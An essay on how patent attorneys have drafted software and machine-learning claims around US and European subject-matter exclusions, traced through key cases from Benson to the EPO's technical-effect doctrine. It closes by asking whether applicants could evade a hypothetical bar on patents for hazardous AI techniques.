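# Claim drafting around subject-matter exclusions in software patents, and what it implies for a bar on hazardous AI techniques

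## What a patent claims and what an exclusion shuts out

A patent is a government grant that lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. In return, the inventor has to publish how the invention works. Some things cannot be patented, however new or useful they are. These subject-matter exclusions include abstract ideas in the United States and computer programs "as such" in Europe. Patent attorneys have been drafting around them since the early 1970s, often by describing much the same invention in different words, and courts have kept changing the tests in response.

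That history is useful evidence on a question about AI. If a government refused to grant patents on AI techniques it judged hazardous, could an applicant still get one by claiming the technique as generic optimization or data processing? The refusal would leave the technique legal but prevent anyone from owning it, so escaping the rule means obtaining roughly the exclusive right it was meant to withhold. Whether an applicant could do that depends on what exactly a patent covers.

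### The claim and the specification

Two parts of a patent matter here. The specification describes the invention, usually with drawings. Under section 112 of the American patent statute, the U.S. Code's *Specification*, it has to be clear and complete enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention. The claims come at the end. They are numbered sentences that define what other people may not do without the owner's permission. (Strictly, the statute treats the claims as the last part of the specification, but in practice people speak of the two separately.)

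A patent's claims define what it legally protects. As a court wrote in a 1998 opinion, "the name of the game is the claim", and the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) still quotes that line in *Patent Examination Process*, a chapter of its manual for examiners. An examiner may use the specification to work out what a word in a claim means, but may not read a limit into the claim that isn't there.

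The USPTO's training slides, *2024 Guidance Update on Patent Subject Matter Eligibility, Including on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), illustrate the gap between the two parts with an invented example. The applicant has built a neural network (a machine-learning model made of layers of simple connected units) that detects malicious traffic on a computer network and blocks the sender. Claim 1 covers a chip that has an array of "neurons", each with a register, a microprocessor and an input, and circuits that connect the neurons and each store a connection weight. The claim doesn't mention network security, so a company that built the same chip to recognize voices would infringe.

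Each feature in a claim is a limitation, and a product infringes only if it has all of them. Each added feature gives competitors something to leave out, so a short claim is usually broad. Applicants want breadth because a narrow claim protects little beyond the exact thing the inventor built. But a broad claim is more likely to cover something that was already public, or more than the inventor disclosed.

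Applicants handle this by filing claims in layers. An independent claim stands alone and sets out the essential features. A dependent claim refers to an earlier claim, adds something to it, and by law carries all of that claim's limitations. The European Patent Office (EPO) describes dependent claims as covering particular embodiments of the invention in *Independent claims containing a reference to another claim*. Dependent claims also give the applicant a fallback, because if an examiner finds an old document that defeats claim 1, claim 2 may survive with its extra feature.

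Claims also come in categories. American law has four: processes, machines, manufactures (manufactured articles) and compositions of matter. The EPO's *Categories* distinguishes two basic kinds, claims to a physical entity and claims to an activity, and adds that many inventions need claims in more than one category for full protection. For software, that typically means separate claims to a method, a computer system that carries it out, and a storage medium holding the program. The same few pages of specification can support all three.

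### What an application has to pass

Patentability is several separate tests, and a claim has to pass all of them:

- Eligible subject matter: is this the kind of thing patents are for?
- Novelty: does the claim differ from the prior art, meaning everything already public before the filing date?
- Non-obviousness, which Europeans call inventive step: would the difference have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field?
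- Enablement: could that skilled person make and use the invention across the full scope of the claim, without undue experimentation?
- Written description: does the specification show that the inventor actually had the claimed invention in hand?

There is a usefulness requirement too (Europe asks for "industrial application"), though it rarely matters for software.

Passing the other tests does not help an invention pass the first. In *Parker v. Flook* (1978), the applicant had a formula for updating alarm limits, the temperature or pressure readings at which an alarm goes off in an oil-refining process. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the formula was new and useful and that the applicant had discovered it, but still refused the patent. Three years later, in *Diamond v. Diehr*, the Court held that novelty and obviousness have no bearing on whether an invention falls into an eligible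 category.

The enablement and written description requirements are separate from subject-matter exclusions, but they limit how an applicant can recast a claim to get past one. An applicant who rewrites the claim in more general terms must still have taught everything the new wording covers.

An American examiner first reads the whole application to work out what the applicant invented, then decides what each claim means, then searches the prior art. The examiner gives the claim's words their broadest reasonable meaning, which the USPTO justifies on the ground that the applicant can still amend them. The examiner then checks the claim against every requirement and reports all the defects in the first letter. The applicant answers with arguments or new wording. Much of the rewriting that later sections describe happens in this correspondence, where the applicant can see the examiner's objection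 and draft around it.

In *Reminders on evaluating subject matter eligibility of claims under 35 U.S.C. 101*, Kim (2025), the USPTO's deputy commissioner for patents, told examiners in software fields to reject a claim as ineligible only when it is more likely than not ineligible, and never just because they are unsure.

European examiners work in a somewhat different order. The EPO's training text *Patentability* (2024) has them check for excluded matter first, on the grounds that there is no point in assessing the novelty of something that cannot be patented.

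### Excluding a kind of thing and excluding a harm

Most disputes over software patents have concerned exclusions by kind. Judges created the three American exclusions, which do not appear in the statute. They cover laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2026) gives the example that Einstein could not have patented E = mc². The justification is that these are the basic tools of science and engineering, which no single owner should control. In Europe, Article 52 of the European Patent Convention, *Patentable inventions*, provides that mathematical methods, business methods and computer programs, among other things, are not inventions, but it excludes them only "as such". Lawyers have argued over the meaning of that phrase for half a century.

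The exclusions on both lists are poorly defined. In *Eligible Subject Matter at the Patent Office*, Kesan and Wang (2020) argue that courts have long struggled to turn the three American exclusions into a workable test because the exclusions' meaning is unclear. The current two-step Alice test dates from 2014.

Other exclusions depend instead on an invention's purpose or the harm it could do. Article 53, in the EPO's *Patentability*, denies patents to inventions whose commercial exploitation would offend morality or "ordre public", a French term that covers public security and people's physical safety. The standard example is the anti-personnel mine. A mine is a technical invention, but the law refuses the patent because of what people would do with it. The United States has fewer exclusions of this kind, though the USPTO manual lists a bar under the Atomic Energy Act among the eligibility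 requirements.

The EPO currently reads its morality clause narrowly. Its *Matter contrary to "ordre public" or morality* reserves the clause for "rare and extreme cases", where the public would probably find the invention so abhorrent that a patent would be inconceivable. The possibility of abuse alone does not exclude an invention that has an acceptable use, and neither does the fact that some countries prohibit its exploitation by law. Acosta (2024), in *On value-laden patents*, criticizes this narrow reading and wants more room for ethical judgment inside the patent system.

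An examiner can decide whether a claim covers a mathematical method mostly from the claim, the specification and a definition of "mathematical method". To decide whether an invention is too harmful, the examiner also has to predict how people would use it, and the claim may not help much with that. Under American practice, a statement of intended use may not limit a claim at all, and the chip claim above has no stated use beyond running a neural network.

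Some rules mix the two. Article 53 also bars patents on methods of treating the human body, which sounds like an exclusion by purpose. But the same sentence exempts products for use in those methods, so surgeons stay free to operate while drug companies can still patent their drugs. Changing the claim category from method to product is hardly a trick here, because the treaty's drafters deliberately allowed it.

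### Four ways to recast a claim

Recasting means rewriting a claim so that substantially the same invention falls outside an exclusion. The U.S. Supreme Court recognized this problem early, in Flook. Flook's lawyers argued that the method was eligible because it ended with a practical step, adjusting the alarm. The Court answered that a competent drafter could add such a step to almost any formula. By the lawyers' reasoning, someone could have patented the Pythagorean theorem by adding a statement that it was useful in surveying. The majority thought eligibility should not depend on "the draftsman's art".

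It often does depend on it, though, and the techniques come down to four moves:

- Change the claim category. The EPO treats a DNA sequence as mere information, but a DNA molecule comprising that sequence can be an invention.
- Add hardware. A program as such is excluded matter in Europe, but a storage medium that holds the program is not.
- Change the stated problem or purpose. The USPTO treats a general method of detecting anomalies with a neural network as ineligible, and a version aimed at network intrusions as eligible.
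- Raise or lower the level of generality. In the USPTO's view "training the neural network" recites no abstract idea, but naming the training algorithms does.

According to the EPO's *Scope of Article 52(2)(c) EPC exception to patentability*, a claim for a computer-implemented method, a storage medium or a device avoids Europe's exclusion of computer programs, because including any technical means, such as a computer, is enough to make the claim an invention. The applicant must still show an inventive step, which requires a technical effect. American courts are stricter about hardware. Since 2014, adding a generic computer to an abstract idea has not been enough to make it patent-eligible.

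Relabeling a claim's purpose is not enough, because under USPTO guidance merely linking an abstract idea to a field of use does not make it eligible. Kim accepts the network-intrusion claim because, taken as a whole, it improves the technology of detecting intrusions. So the drafter has to write the purpose into what the claimed method does, which narrows the claim somewhat. The resulting patent would not cover someone who uses the same neural network to find anomalies in medical records.

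Generality is the strangest of the four because an applicant can benefit from making a claim either more general or more specific. Training a neural network always involves mathematics, but Kim distinguishes a claim that merely involves mathematics from one that recites it, and only the second needs further scrutiny. A claim that names backpropagation and gradient descent, the standard algorithms for adjusting a network's weights, recites mathematics, but one that leaves them out doesn't, at least on that point. Leaving them out also makes the claim broader, so the applicant loses no scope by rewording it. Adding detail helps when the objection is that a claim covers only a result. The Congressional Research Service describes two USPTO examples of this. A general method of using a neural network to analyze a recording of several speakers fails. The method that passes separates the speakers,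 generates a waveform for each and recombines the waveforms without the unwanted ones.

These are training examples with made-up claims, and USPTO guidance does not bind the courts. The examples are good evidence of what an examiner would allow, but weaker evidence of what would survive a lawsuit.

Whether a recast claim is allowed and how much it is worth are separate questions. The chip claim passes easily, but a rival who runs the same network as software on an ordinary computer does not infringe it. The limits in Flook would have narrowed the patent far less. The claims there covered only the catalytic conversion of hydrocarbons, but the petrochemical and oil-refining industries use many such processes. An exclusion that forces applicants to write claims like the chip claim reduces what their patents cover, even if the patent office never refuses an application.

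### The same moves against a hazard rule

The bar on hazardous AI techniques is hypothetical. When the Congressional Research Service set out options for Congress on AI and patents in January 2026, the eligibility bills it cited would widen what can be patented, and it did not mention denying patents to dangerous techniques. The question is whether applicants would respond to such a bar, if a legislature passed one, with the same four moves they have used against the software exclusions.

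Drafters might be expected to get around a bar on hazardous AI techniques as well, because these techniques are computations, which can be claimed as a method or a machine, with or without their purpose, at nearly any level of detail. But the software exclusions depend on what kind of thing the applicant claims, while a hazard bar would depend on what the thing does in the world. Calling a land mine a "pressure-actuated container" would not get it past the morality clause, because the examiner would still recognize it as a land mine. Few AI techniques are so clearly harmful. A training method that produces a dangerous system may also produce a useful one, and under the EPO's current approach an acceptable use is enough to defeat the objection.

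## 1972–1998: American courts exclude algorithms and drafters claim machines instead

Applicants were recasting software claims before the Supreme Court had decided any software cases. In 1966 a presidential commission recommended against patents on computer programs, mostly because the Patent Office had no workable way to search earlier programs. The commission also complained that applicants who could not claim a program directly were instead claiming a process, or a machine programmed in a certain way, and it wanted this stopped. Congress did not act on the recommendation, so the courts had to deal with the problem.

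### Benson and the number converter

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972) concerned a method of converting binary-coded decimal numbers to pure binary. In binary-coded decimal, each decimal digit has its own four bits, so 53 is 0101 0011 (a 5 and then a 3). In pure binary, 53 is 110101. Claim 13 covered "a data processing method" that made the conversion by shifting and adding. For each 1 in the code for the tens digit, the method adds two 1s to the code for the units digit, at 2 and 8 times the original bit's value, which together make ten times. The 5 is 4 + 1, so it contributes 40 and 10, and the 3 brings the total to 53.

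Claim 8 covered much the same thing but named some hardware, a "reentrant shift register", which is a circuit that stores a row of bits and moves them along. The Court refused both claims 6–0, with three justices not taking part. Because the formula had no substantial practical use except on a digital computer, a patent on using it in a computer would in practice be a patent on the formula, which lawyers call pre-emption. The claims covered every end use, and the Court's examples ranged from operating a train to checking drivers' licenses.

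The U.S. Supreme Court said it was not ruling out patents on all programs, and it would not require every patentable process to use a particular machine or transform a material. It thought Congress should settle the policy. IBM, Honeywell and Burroughs, all computer makers, had filed briefs against the patent.

That left drafters two openings. Both claims were methods, so a machine claim might pass. And if the objection was pre-emption, a claim that left some uses of the formula free might pass.

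The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, which then heard appeals from the Patent Office, accepted both arguments. It had already held in 1969 that a computer with a new program was physically a different machine from the same computer without it. In 1974 it allowed a claim to a computerized record-keeping system because, it reasoned, Benson was only about processes. Judge Giles Rich dissented because the ruling made patentability depend on the form of the claim. In another dissent in 1976, quoted in a U.S. Patent and Trademark Office document, he said a competent drafter could easily define a new program as a process, a machine or both. Rich later wrote the two most important software opinions of the 1990s.

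### Flook and Diehr

Dale Flook's alarm-limit claim tested the pre-emption argument. His method takes a temperature reading, calculates a weighted average of that reading and the previous baseline, adds a safety margin and resets the alarm limit to the result. In the U.S. Supreme Court's worked example, the baseline is 400 degrees, the new reading is 425, the reading gets 80% of the weight and the margin is 50. The new baseline is 420, so the alarm limit becomes 470.

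The lower court had allowed the claim because anyone could still use the formula outside hydrocarbon processing. The Supreme Court reversed, six to three. It treated the formula as if it were prior art and asked whether anything else in the claim was inventive. The Court found nothing, because refineries already monitored temperatures, recalculated alarm limits and used computers to do it. The majority compared the claim to one for using 2πr to find the circumference of a wheel.

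Three years later, in *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result, holding five to four that a process for curing synthetic rubber was eligible for a patent. The Arrhenius equation gives the time rubber must stay in a hot mold: ln v = CZ + x, where v is the cure time, Z is the mold temperature, C is a constant for the batch of rubber and x is a constant for the shape of the mold. The industry had long used the equation, but a press cools by an unpredictable amount while workers load it, so manufacturers had to estimate the temperature and often overcured or undercured the rubber. James Diehr and Theodore Lutton measured the temperature inside the mold continuously, had a computer keep recalculating the cure time, and opened the press automatically when the time was up.

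| | Flook (refused) | Diehr (allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Catalytic conversion of hydrocarbons | Molding synthetic rubber |
| Formula | New | Long known |
| Input | Temperature or another process reading | Temperature inside the mold |
| Calculation | Repeated as readings change | Repeated as readings change |
| Last step of the main claim | Reset the alarm limit | Open the press |
| The claim's opening words | "A method for updating the value of at least one alarm limit" | "A method of operating a rubber-molding press" |

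Flook lost with a new formula, and Diehr and Lutton won with an old one, which seems backwards if patents are meant to reward discoveries. The Diehr majority explained that Diehr and Lutton claimed a process for turning raw rubber into cured rubber, not the equation itself. Other people could still use the equation as long as they didn't combine it with all the other claimed steps. Flook's method only produced a number. His application also didn't explain how to choose the safety margin or the weighting, and it disclosed nothing about the chemistry or the alarm equipment.

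Justice Stevens, who had written Flook, dissented. He pointed out that the Diehr application taught nothing new about rubber chemistry, thermometers or presses either. The Patent Office's appeal board had found that only the calculation steps differed from conventional practice. He also did not see why opening a press mattered more than setting an alarm, which is surely important in a refinery. Justices White and Powell were the only two to change sides between the cases, and their votes changed the result.

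Stevens thought the most significant difference between the inventions was how the applicants' lawyers had drafted the claims. He reprinted an exercise by two commentators, Blumenthal and Riter, who had rewritten Diehr's claim in Flook's format. The rewritten claim was for "an improved method of calculating the cure time". It used the same inputs and equation, and ended with the computer giving an output signal. The commentators concluded that even the lower court, which was friendly to software patents, would probably have refused it.

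This is good evidence that drafting mattered, but the two versions aren't quite equivalent. The rewritten claim omits the step of opening the press, so it would cover someone who only calculates cure times. Diehr's actual claim covered only people who run a press using the calculation, but it was probably not much narrower, since there is little reason to calculate a cure time except to decide when to open a press.

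### Why the warning was hard to apply

The Diehr majority endorsed Flook's warning about the draftsman's art and agreed that adding trivial steps after a calculation could not make a formula patentable. Yet the two majorities reached opposite results on very similar facts.

A court can follow the warning only if it can identify the invention by some means other than reading the claim. In Flook, the Court set the formula aside and looked at what remained. The Diehr majority objected that this approach, taken far enough, would make everything unpatentable, because every invention relies on some principle of nature, and applying a principle tends to look obvious once you assume people already know it. The majority therefore insisted on reading the claim as a whole. But the drafter decides what the claim contains, and a good drafter will include a machine, such as the press in Diehr.

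Neither opinion gave a test for when a final step is trivial. The lawyers also disagreed about how much Flook had decided. At the oral argument in Diehr, a Supreme Court justice read aloud Flook's one-sentence summary of its holding, which was in a footnote. The government's lawyer answered that his interpretation came from two paragraphs of the main text, which the lower court had declined to follow.

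Stevens wanted a much blunter rule, which fell one vote short. It would have made a process involving a program ineligible unless the process contributed something that did not depend entirely on using a computer. Drafters would have found this harder to get around, because adding an old press or alarm would not have helped. The rule would also have excluded Diehr's process, which many people would regard as an ordinary industrial improvement.

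### The algorithm as a machine

In 1982 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit took over patent appeals and adopted its predecessor's precedents. Its most important response to *Benson* was *In re Alappat* (1994).

Kuriappan Alappat and two colleagues found a way to draw smoother lines on a digital oscilloscope, an instrument that displays electrical signals. Steep lines look jagged on a screen made of pixels. Their method sets each pixel's brightness according to its distance from the line. In the simplest version, brightness is 15 × (1 − d/h), where h is the height of the line segment and d is the pixel's vertical distance from one end of the segment. For a segment 7 pixels high, a pixel 2 above the end gets 15 × 5/7, or about 11 out of 15.

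The applicants claimed none of this as a method. Claim 15 was for "a rasterizer", a device that turns a list of line data into pixel brightness data. Its parts were:

- "means for determining the vertical distance" between the ends of each line segment;
- "means for determining the elevation" of a row of pixels;
- "means for normalizing" those two values, which scales them up;
- "means for outputting illumination intensity data" as a set function of the results.

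Every part of the claim is a piece of arithmetic with "means for" in front of it. The examiner rejected the claim, a three-member panel of the appeal board reversed the examiner, and an enlarged panel that included the Commissioner of Patents then reinstated the rejection. The enlarged panel reasoned that "means for" calculating something covered every possible way of calculating it, and that the claim was therefore a method claim written as a machine.

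The Federal Circuit disagreed, six to two, in an opinion by Judge Rich. Under the patent statute, a claim to a "means for" doing something covers only the structures that the specification describes for doing it, plus their equivalents. Alappat's specification described arithmetic circuits, shifters and a memory chip. These were all standard parts, but because of them the court read the claim as covering a machine, which produced "a useful, concrete, and tangible result". The court distinguished earlier cases that applicants had lost because their specifications apparently described no such structure. So a drafter who wanted a machine claim now also needed to describe some circuits.

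Describing circuits might have narrowed the patent badly. Alappat said in his own brief that any employable circuit designer could get around a claim limited to those particular components. But he also argued that a general-purpose computer running suitable software was equivalent to the circuits, and the court accepted that the claim could cover such a computer. It said that programming a general-purpose computer "creates a new machine". Alappat therefore got past the exclusion by describing hardware, without giving up the software version.

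Chief Judge Archer's dissent called this "a charade", because the patent office would have to refuse a patent on a method of calculating certain numbers but allow one on a computer that calculated them. He compared Alappat to a composer. Nobody can patent a song, but a compact disc with a new song on it has a new pattern of pits, so on the majority's reasoning it looks like a new manufactured article. He also argued that a player piano doesn't become a new machine each time someone changes the roll. The piano is the more awkward example for the majority, because a new roll, like a new program, does change what the machine does.

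### The program as a disk

A year later, the patent office accepted something close to Archer's compact disc. The applicant in *In re Beauregard* (1995) was IBM, which had opposed the patent in *Benson*. Its program filled in polygons on a computer display, and IBM claimed it as an article of manufacture, a computer-usable medium with the program code on it. The patent office had rejected the claim under an old rule that printing new information on a known object doesn't make the object patentable. During the appeal, the Commissioner gave up that position and agreed that programs on a physical medium such as a floppy disk were eligible for patents. Since the two sides no longer disagreed, the Federal Circuit sent the case back without deciding the question.

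Attorneys still call these "Beauregard claims", after a case in which the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office conceded the point and the court never approved the claims. In the same period, the office issued guidelines telling examiners to read the whole specification and look for a practical application, instead of starting by asking whether a claim recited a mathematical algorithm.

### One calculation in three claims

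By this point, a drafter could have written Flook's alarm calculation in three claim categories. Here B is the old baseline, T the new temperature reading, F the weighting and K the safety margin:

- **Method:** A method of updating an alarm limit, comprising measuring a temperature T, calculating a new baseline (1 − F)B + FT, and setting the alarm limit to the new baseline plus K.
- **System:** A system for updating an alarm limit, comprising a sensor that measures T, a memory that stores B, F and K, and a processor configured to calculate (1 − F)B + FT and set the alarm limit to the result plus K.
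- **Medium:** A storage medium containing instructions that cause a processor to receive T, calculate (1 − F)B + FT, and set the alarm limit to the result plus K.

With the readings from the Supreme Court's example, the method, the system and the disk all set the alarm at 470 degrees, and a programmer would write the same code for each. The Court refused the method claim in 1978. The system claim would probably have passed in 1994 if the specification described suitable circuits, and the disk claim would probably have passed a year or two later.

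The form of the claim does change who infringes. A refinery infringes the method claim by carrying out the steps. A company that builds and sells the control computer infringes the system claim, and a software company infringes the medium claim by selling the program on a disk, even if it never runs it. Applicants therefore had a decent commercial reason to want all three, even without an exclusion to avoid.

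### State Street and the useful result

The Federal Circuit's *State Street Bank & Trust Co. v. Signature Financial Group, Inc.* (1998) made the choice of category matter much less. Signature's patent covered a computer system for mutual funds that pool their money in a single portfolio. Each day the system calculates each fund's share and divides the income, expenses, gains and losses among the funds. Claim 1 was for "a data processing system", with "computer processor means" (a personal computer), "storage means" (a data disk) and five further means for processing the accounts.

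The application originally had six machine claims and six method claims. According to Signature, the examiner considered rejecting them as ineligible. Signature cancelled the method claims, and the examiner allowed the machine claims. State Street Bank later tried to license the patent. When the talks failed, it sued to have the patent declared invalid and won in the trial court.

The Federal Circuit reversed, again in an opinion by Rich. It held that turning dollar amounts into a final share price was a practical application of mathematics, because the price was "a useful, concrete and tangible result" that regulators and traders relied on. The court also rejected a separate exclusion for business methods. It said that whether a claim was for a machine or a process mattered little for eligibility, so on that view Signature needn't have cancelled its method claims.

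Flook would probably have won under this test. An alarm limit that warns refinery workers of danger seems at least as useful as a share price, and both are numbers. The Federal Circuit couldn't overrule the Supreme Court's decision in Flook, but it read the Court's cases as excluding mathematics only until someone puts it to practical use, so the exclusion barred very little. The Supreme Court didn't intervene for a long time. *Alice's Aftermath* (Daily, 2017) describes the Court's 2010 ruling on eligibility as its first significant statement on the subject since Diehr.

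### Evasion or correction

One reading of these years is Archer's, that drafters beat the rule by changing the form of their claims. The best evidence comes from what applicants did while they still thought that form mattered. Signature dropped six methods, kept six machines and got its patent. In a 1979 case that the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office document also discusses, the applicant admitted at oral argument that the steps his "means" performed would be ineligible as method claims. (He lost anyway.)

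The other reading is that the rule was wrong, or at least much too broad, and the courts repaired it. Justice Stewart had argued in his Flook dissent that thousands of patented processes must contain some step that nobody could patent alone, and that questions about novelty belonged under patent law's other requirements. Judge Newman argued similarly in Alappat that mathematics, like chemistry, is a body of abstract principle that engineers use to build things. She also thought it irrelevant whether a device's structure was hardwired or programmed. This seems right, if limited. If a circuit that smooths the lines on an oscilloscope is patentable, it would be strange for the invention to become unpatentable when an engineer replaces the circuit with software.

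Rich's record fits this second reading better than one might expect. He objected to the distinction between machines and methods in 1974, when it helped applicants, and he had largely abandoned it by 1998. What changed was which way the neutral rule cut. In the 1970s he read Benson as excluding programs however applicants claimed them, and in State Street he treated them as eligible however applicants claimed them. (The Supreme Court's 2014 Alice decision kept the neutrality and reversed the outcome.)

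Both readings seem partly right. Diehr looks like a correction, since the patent left nearly everyone free to use the equation. The bargain over Signature's claims looks like evasion of the rule as the examiner understood it, though the Federal Circuit later decided that the rule was much narrower.

An obvious precaution for a bar on hazardous AI techniques would be to state that it applies in every claim category. The Patent Office tried this with software in guidelines it proposed in 1966 and adopted in 1968, which treated a program as unpatentable whether claimed as a process or as an apparatus. The guidelines didn't last, because the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals began dismantling the doctrines behind them that same year. A statutory bar would have a firmer basis than an agency's guidelines, but the Federal Circuit would still decide on appeal how broadly to read it.

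## 1973–2026: Europe excludes programs "as such" and asks for a technical effect

European governments wrote their exclusions into the European Patent Convention in 1973, a year after Benson. Article 52(2) excludes computer programs, mathematical methods, business methods, discoveries, scientific theories, aesthetic creations, rules for mental acts and games, and presentations of information. Article 52(3) limits each exclusion to the listed subject matter "as such".

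The treaty defines neither "program" nor "as such". On a wide reading, an applicant can't have a patent if the only new thing in the application is a program. On a narrow reading, the treaty excludes just the program itself and lets through anything that uses one. In 2000 the member states considered dropping programs from the list and decided to keep them. Since the wording has stayed the same, nearly all the change has come from the EPO's Boards of Appeal, the tribunals that hear appeals against its decisions. (Decisions of the ordinary boards have numbers starting with T. An Enlarged Board, whose decisions start with G, rules on points of law.)

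Member countries also grant patents through their own offices, under national statutes with much the same list of exclusions. British courts interpreted that list differently from the EPO for about twenty years, until a February 2026 case about a neural network that recommends music.

### How any hardware became enough

Vicom (T 208/84, 1986) concerned a faster way to filter digital images. Such a filter replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it, for example to sharpen edges. A 9-by-9 filter needs 81 multiplications per pixel. Four passes with a 3-by-3 filter cover the same area with only 36, and Vicom's method approximated a large filter by repeating a small one in roughly this way. The examiners refused the application as mathematics and a computer program.

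The Board disagreed. It reasoned that an image is a physical entity, even when a computer stores it as an electrical signal, so a process that changes the image is technical. But it thought a method of filtering "data" would remain abstract if the claim didn't identify what the data represented. The arithmetic is the same either way, but naming images made the claim eligible. It also meant the applicant had no claim against people who used the same filter on a table of share prices.

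The Vicom Board decided whether the exclusion applied by looking at what the claim as a whole added to known technology. This "contribution approach" makes drafting fairly hard, because including an old computer in a claim adds nothing to known technology. The boards abandoned it over the next two decades.

In IBM (T 1173/97, 1998), the examiners had accepted claims to a method and a system for recovering from failures in a computer system, but refused claims to the program. The Board reasoned that every program causes electrical currents when it runs, so currents alone couldn't make a program patentable. The program needed a "further technical effect" beyond this normal interaction with the hardware, such as controlling a machine or improving how the computer works. An applicant could directly claim a program that could produce such an effect when run. IBM had obtained much the same concession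 from the American patent office three years earlier, in Beauregard. The Board also thought comparisons with the prior art belonged under novelty and inventive step, and had little place in deciding what was excluded.

Pension Benefit (T 931/95, 2000) briefly made the claim category decide whether a claim counted as an invention. The applicant claimed a method and an apparatus for running a pension scheme. The Board refused the method as a business method as such, even though it used a computer. It accepted the apparatus as an invention because a programmed computer is a physical object built for a purpose. The apparatus claim still failed, because its improvement was economic and the Board would not count that towards inventive step.

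The Hitachi decision (T 258/03, 2004) removed the difference between the claim categories. The case concerned an online auction in which the price falls until someone accepts it. Network delays could put some bidders at a disadvantage, so Hitachi had every bidder submit a desired price and a maximum price in advance, and a server worked out the winner. The Board held that a method using any technical means is an invention, and acknowledged that this would cover writing with pen and paper. English judges called this the "any hardware" approach. But Hitachi also lost, because in the Board's view it had changed the auction rules to avoid the delay rather than solving a technical problem by technical means.

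The EPO's president asked the Enlarged Board in 2008 whether these decisions contradicted each other. In G 3/08 (2010) the Enlarged Board found no real conflict and declined to answer the questions, but it explained that under the existing case law a claim to a program on a storage medium would never fall within the exclusion, just as a claim to a cup with a picture on it would never count as a claim to a picture. Chief Judge Archer used a similar example in Alappat, a compact disc, but as a reason to reject the rule.

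The Enlarged Board had little reason to worry about this, because claims in Pension Benefit and Hitachi had got past the exclusion and still failed on inventive step, which had become the difficult part of the test.

### Which features count towards inventive step

The method for judging inventive step comes from COMVIK (T 641/00, 2002). Comvik's SIM card held two subscriber identities, and the user could switch between them to separate the costs of work and private calls. The Board treated splitting the bill as a commercial aim that could be given to an engineer. It then asked whether an engineer with those instructions would have found the technical arrangement obvious, and decided that the claim lacked an inventive step.

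Examiners now apply the same reasoning to machine learning. Suppose an applicant files this claim, in which R is a new training procedure that gives extra weight to rare examples:

A computer-implemented method comprising:

- (a) receiving vibration readings from a sensor on a pump;
- (b) training a neural network on past readings using procedure R;
- (c) using the network, on a server, to estimate the probability that a bearing is failing;
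- (d) choosing a repair date that avoids the weekend rates in the owner's maintenance contract;
- (e) sending an alert to an operator's screen.

The closest prior art is a monitoring system with features (a), (c) and (e). Its network was trained in the ordinary way and missed many failures because it had few examples to learn from.

| Feature | In the earlier system? | Contributes to technical character? |
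|---|---|---|
| (a) Vibration readings | Yes | Yes |
| (b) Training with R | No | Yes, it makes the monitoring more reliable |
| (c) Estimate of bearing failure | Yes | Yes |
| (d) Choice of repair date | No | No, it saves money under a contract |
| (e) Alert | Yes | Yes |

The claim differs from the earlier system in (b) and (d). The examiner ignores (d) when looking for an inventive step, but can include it in the problem as a constraint, as with the split bill in COMVIK. The technical problem is then to detect bearing failures more reliably when examples are rare, in a system that also has to schedule repairs around weekend rates. If an earlier article had recommended R for detecting faults in gearboxes, using it on a pump would probably be obvious. If nobody had suggested anything similar, the claim involves an inventive step.

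Without the pump, the claim covers receiving data records, training a neural network on them with R, and using the network on a server to sort new records into classes. The claim still passes Article 52 because it includes a server. But sorting unspecified records is not a technical purpose, so R no longer contributes to anything technical, and the examiner treats it as mathematics given to a programmer to implement. The remaining problem is how to run R on a server, and writing the code to do that is obvious.

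The result would be the same even if R were the best training procedure ever devised. The server doesn't help because servers are already known, and adding a memory, a network connection and a screen to the list would not help either.

This somewhat resembles Flook, where the U.S. Supreme Court treated the formula as if it were prior art. The European method is more generous because mathematics counts when it helps solve a technical problem. Flook's formula might well have counted, since he used it to monitor a chemical process, though he would still have had to show that it wasn't obvious.

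The Board of Appeal decision Duns (T 154/04, 2006) summarized the case law, and the UK Intellectual Property Office (UKIPO) reprints its main principles in a notice to examiners, *Search and Examination of UK Patent Applications under the Patents Act 1977* (2026). Under these principles, non-technical features may dominate a claim, but they count only to the extent that they interact with the claim's technical subject matter to solve a technical problem.

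Simulations are a hard case for the technical-effect requirement, because a simulation can describe a technical system in detail without affecting one. In G 1/19 (2021), Bentley Systems claimed a computer simulation of a crowd of pedestrians moving through a building or similar space. Architects could use the results to design a railway station with fewer bottlenecks, but the same results could just as easily be used in a video game. The Enlarged Board held that a simulation could solve a technical problem, but that accurately modelling technical or physical principles wasn't enough by itself. If an applicant relies on a later technical use of the calculated numbers, the claim has to be limited to that use, at least implicitly.

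### Why European applicants name a purpose

The EPO's guidelines for examiners apply these decisions to AI. They treat neural networks and other machine-learning models as abstract mathematics, whether or not they have been trained. Such mathematics can contribute to an invention's technical character if it serves a specific technical purpose or is adapted to a specific technical implementation.

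Using a neural network in a heart monitor to find irregular heartbeats is a technical purpose, and so is classifying images or speech from low-level features, such as the edges in a picture. Classifying documents by their text alone is not a technical purpose, and neither is classifying abstract data records. The guidelines apply this even to "telecommunication network data records" if the claim doesn't indicate a technical use for the classification.

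Under the guidelines, "controlling a technical system" is too vague a purpose because it could describe almost anything. The claim must also connect the purpose to the mathematics, usually by specifying the calculation's inputs and how its output is used. Adding "for use in industry" to the generic claim to sorting records is therefore not enough. When the purpose is technical, steps for collecting the training data and training the model can also count, which is why R counted in the pump claim.

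The implementation route doesn't require a field of use. For example, an applicant might design a training algorithm so that a graphics processor does the heavy parallel calculations and an ordinary processor does the preparatory steps. The guidelines accept this because the design takes account of how the hardware works. An algorithm that is merely faster than earlier algorithms on any computer doesn't qualify.

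This gives most European applicants a strong reason to name a purpose. *Emotional Perception and the limits of technical character at the UKIPO*, by the patent attorneys Marks & Clerk, calls technical application the "get out of jail free card" for many software inventions. The firm is uneasy that two inventions with identical code may get different treatment if one is for medicine and the other for finance.

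A stated purpose would help in applying a bar on hazardous AI techniques, but the applicant chooses it. Someone whose training method had both harmless and dangerous uses would name a harmless one, and could do so honestly. The patent would then generally cover only that use, so the bar would have partly succeeded if its aim is to withhold exclusive rights over the dangerous one. An applicant who used the implementation route could get broader protection, since a claim to training a model efficiently on graphics processors may cover every use of the model.

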